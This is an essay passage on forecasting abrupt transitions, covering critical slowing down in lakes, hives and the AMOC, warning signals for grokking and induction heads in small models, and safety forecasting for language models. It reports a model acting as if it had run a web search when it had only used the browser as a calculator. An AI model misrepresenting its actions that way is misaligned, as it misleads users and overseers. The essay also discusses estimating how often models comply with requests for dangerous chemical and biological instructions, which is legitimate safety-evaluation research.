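The obvious way to test these signals is to check whether they preceded past collapses. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes such tests on ancient climate shifts, though researchers chose these cases because the climate had tipped. In one test, data from Pacific sediments gave an excellent prediction of when the Earth cooled from a "greenhouse" to an "icehouse" state, about 34 million years ago.

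In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that testing warning signals only on systems that collapsed can mislead. They simulated populations that could either thrive or collapse, and kept conditions constant so that none was approaching a tipping point. A few collapsed anyway, by chance. In those populations, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before the collapse, as theory predicts for a system nearing a tipping point. The fallacy in the title is that of a prosecutor who searches a large database for a match and treats the match as proof of guilt, without considering how many innocent people the search covered.

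The pattern shows up only if measurements are frequent enough to catch the final decline. Boettiger's online notebook entry *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (2012) describes an earlier trial in which 129 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed. The collapsed populations looked no different from the survivors, apparently because the measurements were too far apart.

The ecologist John Drake suggested that rising variance and autocorrelation might still help forecast collapses that happen by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied by simulating a system with only one stable state, which therefore cannot tip. The same "warning" appeared whenever the system wandered far from that state, because large chance deviations are rare but fast. The typical wait for a deviation of size *L* grows with exp(*L*²/*σ*²), where *σ* is the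 noise level, while the time the deviation takes grows only with log(*L*/*σ*). Going from a deviation of 2*σ* to one of 3*σ* multiplies the wait by about 150 but makes the deviation take only about 60% longer. To move that far that quickly, a system has to take many steps in the same direction, which raises both variance and autocorrelation. By the time the rise is visible, either the collapse is already under way or the system is about to drift harmlessly back.

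### Measuring hits and false alarms

In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured how often the signals would raise a false alarm. They started from three records:

- a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment (40 measurements)
- water fleas in a laboratory tank that experimenters were pushing towards collapse (16 measurements)
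- Antarctic ice-core data from before an ice age (121 measurements)

They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. They then checked how well an indicator could tell the two groups apart.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible alert threshold gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which shows how many false alarms a given hit rate costs. Boettiger and Hastings compared the usual indicator, a rising trend in variance, with one that asks how much better the tipping model fits the data than the stable model does:

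| Record | False alarms at a 90% hit rate: variance trend | False alarms at a 90% hit rate: model fit | Hit rate at 5% false alarms: variance trend | Hit rate at 5% false alarms: model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

On the ice-core record, the variance trend did no better than sounding alarms at random. Comparing model fit had a 0% error rate there but was much less reliable on the two shorter records. All of these figures are generous, because every artificial record came from one of the two models that the comparison assumes. The 0% error rate means that the ice-core data are good enough to tell those two models apart, but it does not rule out other explanations of the ice age.

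Many researchers judge a trend with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 if an indicator rises throughout, −1 if it falls throughout and near 0 if it has no trend. They usually calculate the indicator over a moving window. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the indicator drifts up or down for long stretches even when the system is stable. In one simulated stable population, autocorrelation rose with a *τ* of 0.7. The standard significance test for *τ* assumes independent values, so with enough data it will give a significant result whether or not there is a real warning.

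### Tests on lakes and beehives

Lakes are the textbook example of tipping points, so the signals should work well there. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first checked which sudden changes looked like tipping. A change counted only if the plankton shifted abruptly, a small change in temperature or nutrients was enough to cause it, and the records showed two separate states that could both exist under the same conditions. Only four of the 18 records (plant and animal plankton in each lake) qualified. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin did not qualify, although earlier researchers had reported a sudden shift there.

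This gave O'Brien and colleagues 44 series that were heading for a transition and 242 that were not. Most earlier tests lacked series without a transition. Only four transitions qualified, and many of the series describe the same lake, so the 44 are weaker evidence than 44 independent series would be. The team also prepared the data in whichever way gave the best predictions for the lakes with transitions, so the results probably overstate how well the signals work.

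Even so, most signals did no better than a coin toss. The best approach, which combined several species and added new data as it arrived, classified 71% of cases correctly with yearly data and 59% with monthly data, but both 95% intervals included 50%. EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to detect approaching tipping points, flagged 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition but also 80% of the others. Another version, trained on rescaled data, had a hit rate of 12% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, so an alarm from it suggested, if anything, that a transition was less likely.

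The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Two early-warning signals, variance and autocorrelation, rose as the lake approached its shift. The experimenters had an advantage over outside observers of an economy because they knew what was pushing the lake and controlled how fast it changed. The experiment also covered only one lake, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

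*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a warning signal can exist without being useful. The study began with mathematical models of a honey bee colony in which deaths among foraging bees slowly increase. The models have a critical point, and recovery slows near it. But in simulations with one year of data, the team found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they took measurements. With much longer records, signals emerged after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, while mites can destroy a colony in one or two.

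They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy, recorded every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Five hives had infestations of *Varroa* mites, and four of those collapsed. Beekeepers had treated the other five, and all of them survived. Proverbio and colleagues summarised each indicator by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen colony that collapsed scores higher than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

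| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain average beat both theoretical signals, but it was not much use either. At the threshold that Proverbio and colleagues chose as the best compromise for the 20-minute data, it eventually triggered warnings in all ten hives. With daily averages, it triggered warnings in all six hives that survived but only two of the four that collapsed. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, since moving a single collapsed colony from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by at least 0.2. All the infested hives also stood together, 4 km from the treated ones, so even a high AUC might have reflected the location.

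### Dating a collapse that nobody has observed

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, and it keeps western Europe mild. A collapse would be disastrous, and modern records contain no example of one. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem, because past events can't validate the method, and concludes that a very strong theory should come first.

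Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen nevertheless estimated when the AMOC would tip. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, and *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline would take 29 to 67 years of measurements. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and autocorrelation in this record have been above their earlier range since about 1970. They assumed a saddle-node bifurcation and a steadily rising pressure, and extrapolated the change to the point where the circulation would stop recovering from disturbances. One method gave 2057 and another 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109.

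That interval assumes the model is right, because Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated it by simulating their fitted model 1,000 times and re-estimating the date each time. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, outside the original interval. They prefer subtracting it twice because that best matches more direct estimates of the current, but a date meant to guide policy shouldn't depend this much on one correction to the data. In their preprint, they described the conditions for an early warning as only "marginally fulfilled" by the 150-year record.

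Climate models point to a lower risk this century. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in any of the latest models it assessed, although it was less confident in that finding than before. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argue that such models may make the current look too stable, partly because their builders tuned them to match the historical climate. The disagreement is hard to settle because neither side has a real collapse to compare with.

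Simulated collapses are the best available substitute for observed ones. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found that the signals gave up to 250 years' notice, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse in another model and found that the statistical signals depended on the period analysed. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) adds that the current may fail one region at a time, and that it would then be hard to tell from the signals whether a partial or a full collapse was coming, or when.

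Some of these researchers have turned to signals based on the physics of the AMOC itself. Van Westen and colleagues propose monitoring how much fresh water it carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In a later simulation, reported in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. These signals lack the main attraction of critical slowing down, which was that it required little knowledge of the system.

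### Transitions that the theory does not cover

Even with perfect data, critical slowing down can warn of only some sudden changes:

| What happens | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| Pressure slowly pushes the system to a tipping point | Signals beforehand, which enough data should reveal |
| A chance fluctuation carries it into another state | No warning before the fluctuation starts |
| Pressure changes faster than the system can adjust | Little or no warning, and the system may tip before the usual threshold |
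| A sudden outside blow knocks it over | No warning |
| It changes smoothly, with no tipping point | Signals may appear anyway |

Even the first row has exceptions. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) presents fairly simple ecological models that collapse at a true tipping point without showing the usual signals. Slowing down may affect only some combination of the variables, and a researcher who measures a different one can miss it. False alarms also occur. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce the signals but never tip.

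Rapidly changing conditions probably matter most for AI, and researchers have studied their effect in the laboratory. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, used a one-metre tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. When they raised the power slowly, the air in the tube began to vibrate violently at about 600 watts, a kind of instability that can destroy rocket engines. They then varied how fast they raised the power. Autocorrelation rose well before the vibrations began, but variance rose only at about the time they started. The faster the power increased, the less warning autocorrelation gave, with the warning time roughly following an inverse power law. At very high rates, it could be too short for anyone to act.

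### What it would take to warn of an AI-driven transition

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The conventional view is that the catastrophe would be *decisive*, a sudden and overwhelming event caused by superintelligent AI. The *accumulative hypothesis* is that smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social risks, could gradually build up until they pass a critical threshold. Critical slowing down is unlikely to give warning of a decisive catastrophe, which might resemble a sudden external shock. It fits the accumulative hypothesis better because that hypothesis involves gradual pressure and a threshold. On a much smaller scale, AI-assisted fraud might slowly erode trust in online payments until people abandoned them.

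The signals would work only if online payments had a tipping point. They might have one if each customer who left made shops less willing to accept online payment, which drove away more customers. If use fell steadily as fraud rose, there would be no tipping point to detect. Assuming one would be risky, given how few of the lake records qualified. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) likewise cites a large review of field data that rarely found threshold responses in ecosystems.

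The pressure would also have to build slowly compared with the time people take to adjust. METR's time horizon for AI models has recently doubled about every 131 days, which is almost a sevenfold increase in a year. Abilities reach society more slowly because people take time to adopt new tools. But if banks and customers need a year to adapt to each new kind of fraud, the change could easily be too fast for the theory to apply.

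Even a slow change would take a lot of data to detect. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for the length of record *T* needed to detect a rise in variance when the recovery rate falls from *r*₀ to *r*:

*T* > 2*q*² × [(*r*/√*r*₀ + *r*₀/√*r*) / (*r*₀ − *r*)]²,

where *q* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If *r* falls from 1 to 0.25, *T* is about 69 units of time. The analyst needs one record of that length from before the slowdown and another from after it. A unit here is the time in which a shock originally faded to 37% of its size. If trust takes six months to recover that far from a scandal, each record has to cover about 35 years. If it takes a week, 16 months is enough.

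AI chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, so the method could work only for things that recover within weeks and that somebody measures often, such as prices or daily payments. Yearly surveys of public trust are far too sparse. Interpolating between them would make the problem worse because, as Boettiger and Hastings point out, interpolation creates artificial autocorrelation. AI may also make shocks larger, which would raise the variance even if the system were no closer to tipping.

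Financial markets are the closest thing to an economic test, and they have long records with frequent observations. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found no critical slowing down before financial crashes, although variability rose before every known crash in the study. Variability also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed, and its rise did not indicate when a crash would come.

Nobody appears to have tested critical slowing down on a social or economic transition driven by AI. Researchers could measure false alarms now, for example by applying the signals to decades of monthly employment figures for a hundred occupations and counting the warnings that were not followed by a collapse. To estimate a hit rate, they would need a system that tips often and takes few resources to run. Small neural networks are one candidate, because they sometimes change abruptly during training.

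## Producing sudden changes in small models to test warnings

Researchers can make small neural networks change abruptly as often as they like. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card, and with that many runs, researchers can measure an indicator's hit rate properly. They can also create negative cases by training a network so that the event is impossible. Any warning in such a run must be a false alarm, whereas a warning about society that hasn't come true might only be early.

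### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network learned from half of the division table, and they tested it on the other half. In under 1,000 training steps (small adjustments to the network's internal numbers, or weights), it got nearly all of the training half right. It took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half, and barely improved there in the first 100,000. The network had memorised its examples and only much later learned a rule that covered the rest. Power and colleagues named this late, sudden generalisation *grokking*.

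Experimenters can change when the event happens or prevent it. On one task, cutting the training data by one percentage point lengthened the median time to the event by 40–50%. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of task where Power and colleagues had found it.

The jump in test results can hide steady progress inside the network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network adds numbers modulo 113. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations and reads off the answer. They measured how well the network did with only this mechanism and how well it did without it. Both measures changed steadily before the jump. The mechanism was already in place when the jump came, as training removed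 the memorised answers. But Nanda and colleagues could only define these measures after analysing a fully trained network, and a forecaster has to know what to measure beforehand.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a signal that needs no such knowledge. The signal measures how much the result of training on two batches of examples depends on their order. It rose before grokking in all 15 runs on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a task of turning commands into actions. The paper reports the second result as 11 of 11 because it counts only runs in which the signal rose detectably. With slow training, the rise came within the first 3–10% of the wait before grokking. A signal this early is useful only if it stays low in networks that never grok.

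### Induction heads

Language models also change suddenly during training, for example when they learn to copy patterns from earlier in a text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model that has learned to do this will predict "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to *induction heads*. A head is a component that lets a model use earlier parts of a text. An induction head finds earlier places where the current token appeared and makes the model more likely to predict the token that came next.

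The induction head relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the one before it. At the second "cat", the induction head can then search for a token with "cat" in its record, and it finds "sat". Models with a single layer can't form induction heads because they have no earlier layer to supply these records.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training. In multi-layer models of every size, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and during the same period the models became much better at using earlier text. Disabling the induction heads in small models removed much of that ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads provide most of the ability is mainly correlational.

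Since an induction head depends on a previous-token head, the appearance of a previous-token head is an obvious candidate for a warning sign.

### Forecasting thirty runs

Some of the timing depends on the training settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that induction heads form earlier or later depending on the batch size, the length of the texts and how often pairs of tokens repeat. A formula based on those settings gives the same predicted time for every run that shares them, so it can't predict which of several runs with the same settings will change first, as Howe wanted to do.

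Howe trained 30 models with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Another 15 models were negative cases. Ten trained on text without repetition, where copying doesn't help, and five had only one layer. Copying counted as having emerged once a model's advantage on repeated text passed a fixed level at two checks in a row.

It emerged in all 30 runs, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's rule triggered an alarm when a previous-token head's score reached 0.10. The alarm came before the event every time, and none of the 15 blocked models set it off. In the ten without repetition, the score never exceeded 0.061.

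Howe compared this rule with one that watched the model's training loss (its prediction error). The loss rule had an unfair advantage, because Howe gave it whichever threshold worked best in hindsight:

| Alarm rule | Rank correlation with emergence times | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head passes 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss passes its best threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |

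A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the alarms came in the same order as the events. Howe had planned to compare the rules on this measure alone, and they tied. But the loss rule mostly detected the change as it happened, and in at least one run its alarm came 25 steps late. The previous-token rule gave warning about 15% of the run's length in advance.

Neither ranking nor lead time is enough by itself, so Howe argues for always reporting them together, along with the false-alarm rate. An alarm that sounds at the moment of each event ranks the runs perfectly but gives no warning. One that sounds at step 1 of every run gives thousands of steps' notice but can't show which run will change first.

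To predict when events would occur, Howe measured the gap between alarm and event in 15 of the runs and used those gaps to set a prediction interval for each of the other 15. All 15 events fell inside their intervals. The typical interval was 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the range of emergence times, so the alarm allowed more precise predictions than the earlier runs' emergence times alone.

### A language built to fool the rule

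The ten models without repetition were easy negative cases. Previous-token heads were of no use in their language, so the warning sign never appeared. Howe had expected it to appear anyway and cause false alarms.

Howe then designed a language in which the right prediction depends partly on the previous token, so previous-token heads would improve a model's predictions even if it could never learn to copy. Two earlier designs had failed, one because models couldn't learn the language and the other because learning it left them too little training to develop induction heads.

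Howe also tried a combined rule, fixed before the runs began. It sounded an alarm only if the previous-token head was active and the model was already slightly better at repeated text, both at the same check. False alarms among the blocked models were:

| Alarm rule | Simple language | Language built as a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Combined rule | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

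In the trap language, the combined rule also put all ten successful runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The slight improvement in copying would have been a poor warning by itself, because it gave false alarms in 2 of 10 trap-language runs and was almost unrelated to when the ability emerged in the original 30 runs.

If Howe had stopped after the simple language, the previous-token rule would have had a perfect record. Its false-alarm rate depended on the language as much as on the rule. The combined rule might also give false alarms on another language, and zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate well above zero.

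### Which numbers carried over

Howe tested the original rule blind on two new set-ups, fixing every number in advance and scoring the fresh runs once. The predicted interval contained the event in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different language. Neither test produced a false alarm, although each had only three blocked runs.

The success was partly luck, because those changes happened to leave the overall pace of learning much the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, the gap between alarm and event grew 2.27 times. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. A forecast of "about 975 steps after the alarm" would have been badly wrong in both cases.

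Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, however long that took. This suggested multiplying instead of adding:

time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm.

An alarm at step 10,000 would then point to an event at about step 11,900, with a predicted range of 11,100 to 13,600. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed its own blind test. At a learning rate that no earlier run had used, all five events fell within the predicted range. Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84%, or whether it holds for other abilities.

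Howe's 466 grokking runs gave less encouraging results. Some networks learned modular arithmetic and others learned to recognise handwritten digits. Alarm thresholds fitted to either task failed on the other. On digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps without false alarms, but it stopped working on runs in which Howe had altered the training to shift the timing of grokking. The alterations disrupted the same signals that had prevented false alarms in ordinary runs. On arithmetic, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because some blocked networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking.

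Another signal at first looked like an excellent indicator, giving 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on fresh runs. Howe concluded that it had largely been detecting the changes to the training, not the approach of grokking.

All of this is one author's work on small models. The forecasting tests on language models used tiny transformers, artificial languages and a single ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository, not with an independent body. Larger public models give some support, since previous-token heads came before copying in all three model families that Howe checked. But the five suites from one of those families, Pythia, share the relevant settings and all changed at about the same point, so they can't show whether the method would predict differences between individual runs.

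### Estimating the worst case from a small sample

Tests can also miss an event because it is rare. A chatbot may refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test and still comply with one of the billions it receives after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before anyone has seen one.

They start from the fact that a refusal is rarely certain. If a model answers the same request many times, it may occasionally comply. The chance that it does so is the request's *elicitation probability*, *p*, and some requests come much closer to working than others. The method has four steps:

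1. Estimate *p* for every request in the test.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of requests scoring higher) = *a* × score + *b*.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to predict the highest score among *n* requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that the number of zeros in the odds shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. If the most effective of 100 requests works one time in a million, and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in 10,000, the zeros have fallen from six to four, or by a third. At that rate, the most effective of 10,000 requests would work about one time in 460, and the most effective of 100,000 about one time in 60.

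Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and used it to predict the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000. Some predictions must have been much further off, because the average error in the main test was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation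 than checking for any useful answer.

The method assumes that the test contains the same kinds of request as real use, but a small test can easily miss a rare kind. If one request in 1,000 is of an unusually effective type, a test of 100 requests has a 90% chance of including none, but 10,000 later requests will include about ten.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried to forecast the highest probability that a reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With the line fitted to 44 prompts, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, measured at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. The small sample may explain some of this, since Jones and colleagues used at least 100 prompts.

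Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst cases easier to forecast. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts improved the forecasts, but the models they checked no longer gave usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared forecast error to about a third and left nearly all ordinary replies normal. Some of the broken models had even lower forecast error, so choosing by that measure alone would have favored them.

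### What frontier models and society can borrow

AI companies can adopt this testing discipline now. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did much of this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They finalised their predictions before looking at the rates in actual use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

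Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, most predictions were within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, and the simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

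The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. They also warn that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

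Blocked runs are harder to arrange at this scale, because a company usually trains only one copy of its largest model. It could still train several smaller models without the data that a dangerous ability needs, and count how often its indicator gives an alarm. Howe considers a library of such runs the most practical thing companies could take from the experiments. Finding a precursor is a bigger obstacle. Researchers know what has to form before an induction head, but they don't know this for most abilities that worry people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen.

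The calibrated numbers shouldn't be carried over to frontier models or to society. The multiplier of 1.19 describes induction heads in tiny models, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for hacking ability in a frontier model. There is even less reason to expect it to hold for society, which can't be rerun 30 times with different random seeds or compared with a version in which the event is impossible.

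A forecaster can still look for the equivalent of the trap language. For the hacking claim, it might be a model that a company has trained heavily on simulated networks. If that model scores above the alert threshold but does no better than its predecessor against real systems, the test score has given the same kind of false alarm as the previous-token head. The forecaster would then need to pair the score with another signal, such as success on systems unlike the training systems, and test the pair on new models.

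## Arguing from mechanism when there are no outcomes

Howe's previous-token alarm was convincing partly because researchers knew that an induction head can't form without a previous-token head. Forecasters have to rely more on this kind of knowledge of mechanism when nobody can rerun events. They can set out the steps by which a high indicator value would lead to the target event, and other people can check each step even though the event has never happened.

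### From a score to an event

A driving examiner watches someone drive for less than an hour, then decides whether they are safe to drive for decades. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed that people who use a test should write down every inference between the performance and the decision, then look for evidence on each. The inferences and their evidence together form a *validity argument*. For the driving test, the inferences are that the examiner marked accurately, that the learner would do about as well on another day, that good driving in the test means good driving alone at night, and that people who drive this well should have a licence. A test can do very well on the first two and still fail on the third.

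Kane drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described the parts of everyday arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the *grounds*), so he is presumably a British subject (the *claim*). The *warrant* is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. A *rebuttal* is an exception to the rule, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

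The hacking claim needs at least three such steps, and the claim at each step becomes the grounds for the next:

| Step | Warrant | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes the simulated network, so it can break into real company networks | The simulation demands the same skills as real networks | The model has practised on near copies of the test |
| The model can break into company networks, so criminals can use it to do so | Criminals can obtain the model and get it to cooperate | Safeguards or human defenders stop most attempts |
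| Criminals can break into company networks, so an attack costing over $1 billion is likely | Some of them want to do that much damage, and victims can't contain it | Smaller attacks pay better, or victims restore their systems quickly |

The first step concerns construct validity. The other two depend mostly on what attackers and defenders do, so a better benchmark would do little to support them. They are easy to leave out because a company can publish pages of test scores without explaining why the scores matter.

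### Indicators that reassure and indicators that alarm

Some conditions are *necessary* for an event, meaning that it can't happen without them. Others are *sufficient*, meaning that the event will follow if they hold. An indicator of one kind is easy to mistake for an indicator of the other:

| | Indicator of a necessary condition | Indicator of a sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | The event can't happen yet | Says little, because the event may come about in another way |
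| High value | Says little, because other conditions may be missing | The event is coming |
| If the indicator were perfect | 100% hit rate, but possibly many false alarms | No false alarms, but possibly a low hit rate |

Written biology tests are closer to the first kind. A model that knows little virology can't give a would-be attacker much expert help, so low scores were once reassuring. Models now match expert virologists on such tests, so the scores are no longer reassuring. They aren't very alarming by themselves either, because an attack takes more than knowledge.

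Real indicators rarely fit either kind perfectly. Those that can reassure also have a practical weakness because they depend on low scores, and low scores on ability tests are harder to trust than high ones.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Engineers often quantify a chain of this kind with a *fault tree*. They start from the event they fear and work backwards, asking at each stage what would have to go wrong. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives. If the inputs are independent, the probabilities are:

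AND: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose an attacker has to get into a network, spread through it and do lasting damage. The attacker can get in by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. An attacker who tries both has a 44% chance of getting in. If spreading then works half the time, and lasting damage follows in a quarter of those cases, the whole attack has a 5.5% chance of success (44% × 50% × 25%).

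As with the barriers in the Hugging Face example, the result depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If a validity argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the steps all hold or all fail together, it is 80%. Examining each step separately can't show which figure is closer.

A *Bayesian network* can represent the cases in between. It is a diagram with arrows between variables, where each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose that all five links depend on whether the AI model is as capable in real use as in tests, and that there is a 70% chance that it is. Each link has a 95% chance of holding if it is, and a 45% chance if it isn't. Each link still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 55%.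 Evidence for one link also raises the probability of the others. Once someone confirms the first link, the chance that the other four hold is 68%. If the links were independent, it would be 41%, whether or not anyone had checked the first.

The drawback is that someone has to estimate how the inputs are related. Jackson and colleagues point out that going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. They report scepticism at their workshop about very detailed models, which can look precise while resting on poorly supported guesses.

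### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known precedent for estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened is the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, when no large commercial reactor in the United States had suffered a core meltdown. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and *event trees* to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works.

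Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team analysed two plants in detail, using event trees to find the sequences of events that would end in a meltdown and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The team could base many of its inputs on real failures of pumps, valves and switches, even though meltdowns had no track record. It estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

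In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island. American commercial reactors had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown that soon was at most about 2.5%. The accident was evidence that the estimate was too low, but one accident can't prove it. The country has since passed 4,000 reactor-years without a second meltdown at a commercial plant. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown over that many reactor-years is roughly one in five.

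The worldwide record looks somewhat worse for the estimate. At the study's rate, one meltdown would be expected in about 20,000 reactor-years, but there have been three major accidents of this kind, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the rate were right, three or more would happen about 8% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the study covered American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply and three reactors melted down. Rasmussen's team had judged that earthquakes and floods added little to the risk at American plants.

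The study did better at identifying which failures mattered. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Both occurred at Three Mile Island, where coolant escaped through a stuck relief valve and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The analysis was still incomplete, because it dealt mainly with operators failing to act rather than turning down a working system.

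AI risk models can copy the study's structure, but they have no comparable failure records to supply the inputs.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

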